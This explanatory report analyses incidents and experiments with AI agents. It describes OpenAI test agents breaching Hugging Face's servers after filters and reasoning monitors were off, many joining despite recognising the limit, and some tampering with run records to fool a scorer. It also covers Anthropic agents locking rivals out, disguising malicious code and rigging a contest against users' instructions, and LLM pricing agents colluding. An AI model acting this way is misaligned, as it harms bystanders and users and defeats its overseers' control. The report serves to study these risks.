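| 11 July | Agents gain entry to Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion, notifies Hugging Face and makes its role public |

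Hugging Face stopped the intrusion two days after the agents got in, using an automated system that sorts security alerts with a language model. OpenAI took eight days from the break-in, and 54 days from the first unapproved internet access. It had missed or failed to act on several warnings before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

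The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used accounts belonging to four people or organisations on four other services.

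Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the suppliers' filters blocked the work because the records were full of attack commands. They had to switch to a model that they could run on their own machines. Such filters did not block the attacking agents, because OpenAI had turned off its production filters for the test. OpenAI had also left out the standard instructions and automatic reviewer that its public products use, and its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not cover these runs.

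Many agents recorded that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway. One noted that its task did not extend to Hugging Face and paused, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR and Redwood found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. A few refused and left. An agent's recognition of a limit could therefore change its behaviour, but encouragement from other agents usually outweighed it.

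Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. Nearly everything they examined dated from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They can describe that week in detail, but the account of May, June and OpenAI's response depends on information from OpenAI.

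### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the word "rogue" in the title of *AI agents went rogue again*, a Scientific American article that quotes her. People had built agents to find weaknesses in software and then put them in flawed or deliberately permissive tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell says. Calling this "going rogue" makes it easy to overlook the people who chose the agents' task and access. Willison took a similar view of the AISI incident, finding it unsurprising that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and the filters were off.

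Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". There is little sign of the hostility that the word "rogue" suggests. Even when the OpenAI agents tampered with records of their own runs, they were trying to mislead the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

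Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried. Agents from several developers have now taken actions their operators never authorised, whenever those actions looked useful. Hobbhahn argues that the developers have enormous commercial reasons to prevent this and have not managed to. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the exchange with Demir had crossed from autonomous hacking into interactive deception.

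Some of this disagreement comes from confusing who set the agent's goal with whether anyone had permitted the way it pursued that goal. Mitchell is right about the goal, which people had assigned in all three incidents. Nothing suggests that the agents began with secret aims of their own.

Setting a goal does not authorise every way of reaching it, as with Bird's request to move up the waiting list, so "it did what it was asked" is a poor answer to the question about permission. OpenAI had asked for attacks on particular test programs, and agents wrote down that Hugging Face was not one of them. Mitchell's argument still has force, because an agent already told to break into computers is much closer to breaking into the wrong one than an agent told to book a restaurant.

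The term "loss of control" is also imprecise. If it means that people tried to stop an agent and could not, none of these incidents qualifies. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI began stopping the test on the day its own alert arrived. The closest case came after OpenAI's repairs in early July, when agents got around the repairs and the message board returned. But the security staff who led the repairs had erased the board by accident, without knowing it existed, and nobody had designed the repairs to stop agents from communicating. If loss of control instead means that the people in charge did not know what their agents were doing, OpenAI had lost control for weeks.

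Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks commentators have grouped different kinds of failure together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the internet, while Anthropic and Meta each connected a test to it by accident. Martin thinks the failure these cases shared was that nobody was monitoring. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, also warns that treating the testing incidents as one problem will lead companies to the wrong remedies.

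The MJ Rathbun case was not a test, so it can't be explained as a badly isolated one. Of the three cases, it is the best evidence that an agent in everyday use can harm a bystander, but it is weak evidence of lost control, because the operator could have shut the agent down at any time and chose to watch. Its value as evidence of autonomous misconduct also depends on whether an anonymous person's account is true.

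AISI's incident partly supports each side. The permissive set-up largely explains how the agent reached real people, but it explains less well why the agent invented an engineer, since nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The incident would be much stronger evidence for Hobbhahn's view if the agent had clearly known that its targets were real.

The Hugging Face intrusion best supports that view, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, hundreds of them took part, and many had recognised the limit they were crossing. It also best supports the view that the testing was to blame, because OpenAI had left out protections that would probably have changed the outcome, and both explanations can be true.

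### Why the tests give no rate for ordinary use

AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs (8%). Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none were among the remaining 44. None of these rates is an estimate of the chance that an agent somebody uses at home will act against a stranger.

The missing safeguards are the most obvious reason. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the program and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Dividing AISI's 21% by 100, to get about one run in 500, would be unreliable because OpenAI measured that drop on a different test and a different company's models from AISI's. Both tests ask the agent to attack something, which few people do. The tasks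 were also unusually likely to provoke overreach, since some had no legitimate solution.

The runs also influenced one another. Some of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one early action made others more likely. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face joined a single campaign through a shared message board. They were 58% of the agents on the board, but at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Neither percentage measures how often such a campaign would begin.

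None of this shows that the rate in ordinary use is negligible. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but it was examining its own tests, and a laboratory can go back through its records when something looks wrong. Measuring the rate in ordinary use would require counting both the tasks people give their agents and the strangers those agents harm. The strangers are hard to count because they often cannot tell what has happened to them. Demir, for example, thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI wrote to him.

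## Feedback loops that outrun human reaction

Demir could stop the agent that was pressing its code on myNetwork because he had time to get a second opinion. People have much less time when two automatic rules form a *feedback loop*, in which each rule's response triggers the other's. Both rules can look sensible to the people who set them and still produce a result that nobody chose.

### Two booksellers and a $23 million book

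In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. The fifteen used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes checking the page daily and working out both sellers' pricing rules from their prices.

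Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The first rule makes sense for a seller who wants to be slightly cheaper. Eisen's best guess about the second was that bordeebook did not have the book. It would rely on its excellent customer ratings to attract a buyer, then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

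If bordeebook's price starts at *P*, profnath sets its price at 0.9983*P*, and bordeebook then raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983*P*, or about 1.2684*P*. Each cycle adds nearly 27%, so after *n* cycles the price is *P* × 1.2684ⁿ. When the laboratory first looked, bordeebook was asking about $2.2 million. After ten more cycles, the formula gives $23.7 million, which matches the peak Eisen recorded on 18 April.

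Chiodo and Müller's concept paper on collisions gives profnath's multiplier as 0.9963, apparently a misprint, since that would put the peak at only $23.2 million. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) also gives the multiplier as 99.83%.

For any two sellers with multipliers *a* and *b*, prices grow without limit if *ab* is greater than 1, shrink towards zero if it is less than 1, and stay constant if it equals 1. Neither seller can tell from their own multiplier which will happen. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17% by the other seller would have sent prices upwards, and almost any normal profit margin is larger than that.

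A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb. Another seller offering a new copy for $50 might also have stopped it, if both programs followed the cheapest new copy on offer. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's price.

### How speed shortens the warning

Under the same two rules, the price would take about 51 cycles to rise from $134.97 back to its peak. It would take about 29 cycles to rise from $1,000, where a seller might start to question it, to $1 million.

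| One cycle every | $134.97 to $23.7 million | $1,000 to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 51 days | 29 days |
| Hour | 51 hours | 29 hours |
| Minute | 51 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Tenth of a second | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |

Chiodo and Müller suggest the last of these speeds, which computers can easily reach. At that rate, the price of a $20 book would rise above the annual output of the United States in under 12 seconds.

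The damage compounds until a person steps in. At one cycle a minute, a price grows about 11-fold in ten minutes and 1,250-fold in half an hour. If somebody notices the problem after ten minutes and then spends twenty getting permission to act, most of the damage happens while they wait.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value and regained it within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described the sequence of events in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length.

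At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

Tying sales to volume is a reasonable way to avoid swamping a quiet market. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts quickly among themselves, and the program then sells faster. In a simplified model, each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading over the next minute, and the program responds by selling 0.09*k* more. Its sales therefore keep growing if *k* exceeds about 11. Like each bookseller, the fund company controlled only one of the two multipliers. It set the 0.09, but *k* depended on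 other traders.

By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic stop then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed.

Some individual shares kept falling. Many ordinary investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops far enough, and each sale could push the price down further. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The investors who lost money on these trades had no part in the fund's decision to sell.

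### What set off the crash

The joint report attributes the crash to the large sale and to an already unsettled market. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, adds that worsening economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and concludes that "there was no one culprit".

Five years later, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders, close enough to the current price for others to see but far enough away that they were unlikely to trade. The CFTC alleged that the program ran for over two hours before the plunge and put nearly $200 million of downward pressure on the price. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a criminal case, and in a settlement announced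 by the CFTC (2016) he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. A court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million, according to a later CFTC release (2016).

Sarao's admission shows that he manipulated the market that day, but he could not know whether this caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested whether it did, using a complete record of orders timed to the millisecond. They found that orders placed as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and side with the joint report. They cannot rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders, because nobody outside the firms knows what those programs did.

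High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, also came under suspicion. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell. But together with the other traders who buy from sellers and resell to buyers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the fund company had 75,000 to sell. The high-frequency traders may therefore have behaved normally and still been unable to absorb the sale.

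Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund reached the market later and later as the crash developed. Prices began to recover soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the system started labeling the reports as late. The stale data may have frightened buyers away, or the delay may just have been a result of heavy trading.

The large sale in a nervous market remains the best-supported trigger. Chiodo and Müller say that Sarao's spoofing partly triggered the crash, but the order data don't support giving him that much weight.

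### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

The program contained an old feature that Knight had not used since 2003. The feature used a counter to detect when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the feature. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old feature's switch. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders reached that server on the morning of 1 August, the old feature started and could not detect when they were complete, so it kept sending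 more. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the program sending them.

Strictly speaking, Knight's problem was a lack of feedback. Its program did not react to its own results at all, unlike the booksellers' programs, which reacted to each other too closely.

Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had unintentionally sold another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%. Other investors got better or worse prices as a result.

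According to the SEC order, Knight's trading lasted 45 minutes, and the firm "ultimately" lost $460 million on the positions it was left holding. Chiodo and Müller write that Knight lost the money in 45 minutes. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its rule on controlling access to markets (SEC, 2013).

### Noticing, understanding and getting permission

| | Book prices | Flash Crash | Knight Capital |
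|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | About 51 days, if prices began near $135 | 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the pause | About 45 minutes |
| First sign of trouble | Public prices throughout | Public prices throughout | Emails from 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened |
| When people understood it | Eisen, within days | Official findings after almost five months, and still in dispute | Not in time to prevent the losses |
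| Who could act | Either seller, at any time | The fund company and the exchange | Knight's staff, who had no guidance on when to disconnect |

The date of the official findings, 30 September 2010, comes from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Knight's staff had time to notice the problem. Before the market opened, the company's system sent 97 emails naming the old feature, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

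They then tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old feature on those as well. Forty-five minutes was plenty of time to disconnect the program from the market, even without knowing what was wrong with it. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

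Getting permission to act can also take too long. Chiodo and Müller write that the Flash Crash, including the recovery, took 36 minutes, and that a company would probably have needed longer to approve a response involving such large sums. They give no approval times, but their estimate seems plausible. The steepest part of the fall lasted about three and a half minutes, so even someone who already had permission would have had to decide very quickly.

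Some events happen faster than a person can react. Two self-driving cars, for example, can get into a collision in under 0.2 seconds.

### When the person is part of the loop

A loop can also run so slowly that nobody notices it. Chiodo and Müller describe one between a recommender system, the software that chooses what a social media or video site shows next, and the person watching. The system offers something slightly more gripping. The person watches it and becomes a little more interested in that kind of material, so the system offers more of it. Distressing material can hold people's attention especially well, and the selection may drift towards it without the viewer or the site's owner asking for it.

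Suppose distress could be measured, and a viewer will accept material up to 2% more distressing than what they are used to, then gets used to that. After 100 sessions at that limit, the material would be about seven times as distressing as at the start. Either bookseller could see that something had gone wrong at $23 million because they still knew roughly what a book costs, whereas the viewer's sense of what is normal has shifted with the material. The site's figures may also look excellent, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content site.

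Chiodo and Müller support this account with other people's research and do not estimate how often the loop occurs. The loop can also end by itself when viewers get bored or upset and stop watching, because a system that follows their behaviour then tries something else. Not every such change in viewers is harmful. Someone who watches chess videos for a year and then wants harder ones has been through the same process. Whether a change is harmful depends on whether the viewer would be glad of it on reflection, which cannot be determined from a record of what they watched.

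### What changes with language-model agents

Agents built on language models are much slower than trading programs, because the model has to produce text before each action. If an agent took ten seconds to set each price, the book's price would still rise from $134.97 to its peak in eight and a half minutes. An agent could also set up an ordinary pricing program, and the loop would then run at that program's speed.

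In return, an agent can reason about what is happening. An agent pricing *The Making of a Fly* could have seen used copies at $35.54 and concluded that $2 million was absurd. But the hour-long exchange between two agents in *Agents of Chaos* and the attack on Hugging Face suggest that it might not stop.

The same flexibility makes agents harder to predict. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, describes machines' behaviour as generally more predictable and less adaptable than people's. Eisen could forecast the booksellers' prices to the fifth digit. But an agent might choose a different multiplier every time, so nobody could know in advance whether the product of the two multipliers would exceed 1.

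A short test could even suggest that a price is falling when its long-run trend is upward. If two agents' combined multiplier is 0.98 in nine cycles out of ten and 1.27 in the tenth, a test covering only the nine ordinary cycles would show the price falling by 17%. Over all ten cycles the price rises by about 6%, and it keeps rising with each further ten.

Agents may also act in step without responding to each other. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies whose programs each choose 2 a.m., when demand is low, to switch on customers' devices. The combined surge could destabilise the grid. Agents running on the same model and reading the same information could easily make the same choice too.

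Automatic trading does not usually end in a crash, and it has benefits. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite experiments in which trading programs made markets more efficient and reduced price bubbles, though sometimes at human traders' expense. It is uncertain whether language-model agents would do the same, and they may not trade on their own in the main financial markets for some time. Human traders call agentic traders "a long way off", according to a headline listed beside WatersTechnology's *Addressing Real-Time Deficiencies*, and mention the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Those traders have an interest in keeping their jobs, and their view is weak evidence about online shops, where a seller can hand pricing to an agent without anyone's approval.

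## When agents with different instructions share a system or a market

The pricing programs that raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million could only multiply prices, but agents built on language models can account for one another's actions when they plan. Their users may also have incompatible goals. If two teams want conflicting changes to the same software, for example, their agents may resolve the conflict among themselves before either team knows about it.

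Much simpler programs were already undoing one another's work two decades ago. *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017) discusses a study of Wikipedia's bots, scripts that correct spelling, remove vandalism or link articles across languages. The study tracked edits from 2001 to 2010 and found that bots often reversed each other's changes, sometimes for years, even though they were all meant to improve the encyclopaedia. Their disputes continued at a steady rate, whereas those between human editors flared up and then faded. Wikipedia considers the problem minor, which seems fair for links and spelling, although each reversal cancelled a change that somebody had set a bot to make.

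### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much fiercer dispute. Researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same server-side Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At most one copy could succeed. Each worked from its own virtual machine, the program ran on a fourth, and at first no agent knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and observed each one for up to four hours.

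Agents running each of the models quickly took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction. They locked rivals out of the machine, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One agent running Mythos Preview noted that cutting off the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable. Its rivals were following instructions as legitimate as its own. The agents tended to attack without first asking why their work was being overwritten, as people would usually ask a colleague.

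Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. The rest never settled. About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

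Some of the truces came after a Mythos agent had already won by force. It locked the other agents out, then later undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out a task are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may take forceful action sooner.

These shares can't be read as rates for ordinary use, because Anthropic created the conflict and gave every agent wide powers over the shared machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiments, points out that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal work. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but does not describe the case. It also tested only its own models, always against copies of themselves. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all faced the same set-up and the gap between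 98% and less than half is too wide to be chance. The test is useful evidence of how a conflict develops after it starts, but it provides almost no evidence of how often conflicts occur.

### Truces that gave up users' instructions

In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a person to intervene, which gave the choice of language back to people. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "I behaved badly" after hiding a program from the others.

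In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to settle the choice themselves by comparing how well the program performed in each language. The winner would take over the code. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the program and abandoned what their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes this as a failure of delegation, even though the truce succeeded.

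The contest was a collision because the agents decided which two of the three users would be disappointed, by a rule that no user had seen. Two would have been disappointed in any case, and that alone would not make it a collision. Suppose the Go instruction came from a company with ten Go programmers and nobody who knows Rust. A Rust version that answers requests 20 milliseconds sooner could win the contest and leave the company with a program its staff cannot maintain. The agents can easily measure speed on the server, but they cannot measure the staff's knowledge there. Their rule is therefore another incomplete objective, this time written by the agents themselves.

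The contest also went beyond the agents' delegated authority. Someone who tells an agent to rewrite a program in Go has permitted it to do that, and perhaps to stop if it can't, but not to promise on their behalf to accept Rust if Rust turns out to be faster. Similarly, a lawyer can negotiate a settlement for a client but needs the client's agreement before accepting one.

A contest is still much better than sabotage, and its result is easy to reverse if the agents keep the old version and report clearly what they did. Reversing it is harder after a month, when other software may depend on the new version. Such a delay may be more likely after a contest than after sabotage. If agents disable a system, somebody will investigate. After a contest everything works, so a user who doesn't read the agent's report may not learn the result until they open the code.

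Anthropic counts both requests for human help and contests as truces, and does not say how many of the Mythos 5 truces were of each kind. The 98% therefore measures how often the agents stopped fighting, and a model could reach it without returning any decision to a user.

### Agents with compatible instructions

Agents whose instructions don't conflict can work together well. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Running Mythos Preview, they found 266, while agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. This overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and found roughly half of its flaws outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws relative to the text they processed. Only 12 flaws were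 found by both methods, so each found some that the other missed.

Agents did worse when they depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests but merged few of them, because the agents often abandoned changes that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes.

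In some of these groups, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* plausibly attributes this to the chief executive's lack of power to cancel anyone's work. An orchestrator with real control could have prevented the dispute over languages by choosing one before the work began.

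Agents can compete for a scarce resource even when their instructions are compatible. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests for each job accepted.

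Agents competing for the same places can multiply a system's traffic even if none of them is malicious. Suppose a system gives each free place to a request picked at random. If ten agents ask equally often, each has a 10% chance of getting the next place. An agent that doubles its requests raises its chance to 2 in 11, or 18%. If the other nine then do the same, each agent is back at 10%, the system has twice the traffic, and every agent again has a reason to double its requests.

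People waiting for a service rarely go this far, partly because asking is tiresome and others in the queue would object. An agent's user sees neither the effort nor the objections. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on a protocol might help, depending on the model and its instructions. The figures come from one run, so they don't show what usually happens, but they do show how completely a queue can fail to share out a resource.

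### Copies of one model tend to choose alike

The agents flooded the queue partly because they all made the same choice. Anthropic found that agents also chose alike in harmless cases. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop, given no subject, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents differ only in their model, the surrounding program and the information they have received, and when these match, their choices often match too.

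When agents make similar choices, this changes how often the whole system fails, even if each agent is as reliable as before. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance per day of making the same mistake, and the service they use breaks if more than 50 make it at once. If they err independently, about ten do so on a typical day, and more than 50 almost never do. If they are perfect copies in the same situation, all 1,000 err together on one day in 100, on average, and none err on the other days. Both cases average ten mistakes a day. Testing one agent at a time would find the same 1% error rate in both, so it could not show whether the agents err together.

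Real agents fall between these extremes. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and do not all run on Claude. They may still be more alike than the people they replace, especially if most users rely on a few models.

Groups of similar agents can also fail to use information that only one of them has. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, and the decisive evidence was split among them. After discussion, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A user who gives one agent a crucial piece of information therefore can't assume it will affect the group's decision.

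More stubborn agents might do better on that test but worse at cooperating with agents that know something they don't, while more trusting agents are easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Human institutions handle this problem with reputations and rules of evidence, which agents meeting for the first time do not have.

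### When sellers can sustain a high price

Competition depends on sellers making different choices, since one of them has to cut its price first. *Algorithmic collusion* occurs when automated sellers hold prices above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement. Anthropic tested for it with three to eight agents selling in one market, each trying to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

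Even without communicating directly, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices do not prove it. Sellers with identical costs would also match if competition had pushed their prices down to cost, and Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the matched prices were. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

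A high price can nevertheless last without any agreement, and a standard model shows when. In the model, *n* sellers have identical goods and costs. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie share the customers equally. If all the sellers charge the price that maximises their combined profit, that profit is *π* per round and each seller earns *π*/*n*. The *discount factor*, *δ*, is what a pound of profit in the next round is worth to a seller now. If *δ* is 0.9, it is worth 90p.

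A seller that keeps to the high price indefinitely can expect profits worth

*π*/*n* × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)).

A seller that undercuts by a penny wins every customer for one round and earns almost *π*. The model assumes that the others then cut their prices to cost for good, so nobody earns anything afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as profitable if

*π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)) ≥ *π*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

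Sellers can sustain a high price only if their discount factor is at least 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. A high price is harder to sustain in a larger group because each seller has a smaller share to lose but can still gain the whole market by undercutting the others.

Frequent price changes make the condition much easier to meet, since the next round comes sooner. If sellers discount the future at 10% a year, the formula gives these limits:

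| Prices change | Discount factor per round | Most sellers that can sustain a high price |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.909 | 11 |
| Once a month | 0.992 | 126 |
| Once a day | 0.9997 | About 3,800 |

Real markets have newcomers and unpredictable demand, so the true limits are lower. Sellers also need time to notice when somebody undercuts the price, and if they take *k* rounds, the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Eight sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 can sustain the price if they notice within two rounds, but not if they need three. A public listings board helps buyers compare prices, but it also lets sellers detect a price cut at once.

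When the condition holds, a high price can last, but selling at cost is also stable. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) stress in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that this theory does not predict which outcome real pricing agents will reach, so finding out requires experiments.

### Pricing agents in experiments

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not otherwise communicate. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also software. The products were similar but not identical, so undercutting won only some of the rival's customers. The competitive price was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged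 1.92.

The researchers tried two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. One set repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to substantially higher prices than the second, with profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper choosing between them would have little reason to expect this difference.

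The agents' written plans suggest one cause. Only 239 of their 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. The effects are modest, but they show that the written reasoning influenced prices.

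In another test, the researchers told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable, which in theory could lower their discount factor and make collusion harder. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. This may be weak evidence about whether the agents were reasoning as the theory assumes, because with Fish and colleagues' demand formula, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.4. A mild preference for early profit should therefore not affect the price.

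The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, which is 22% above the competitive price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) uses a score that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. GPT-5.2's score is (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43. With three sellers, the same paper gives a competitive price of 1.37 and a monopoly price of 2.00. The gap between these prices is 0.63, compared with 0.45 for two sellers, so buyers have more to lose if competition fails.

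*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna in the two-seller market. Collusion formed in three of five markets, and in the other two prices stayed above the monopoly level. Prices that high cost the sellers money as well as the buyers, so they look more like a misjudgement than successful collusion. When the researchers replaced a colluding firm with a new one, the new firm opened near the highest price mentioned in its instructions, so the collusion ended but prices did not fall.

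In a second market, an auction with five sellers and five buyers, all the sellers asked the same price every hour. They kept that price for ten more hours after researchers removed the pressure to raise profits and wiped the sellers' memories, because the sellers could still read the public record of trades and match the price. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each seller had only one item to sell per hour and could gain nothing by undercutting the others.

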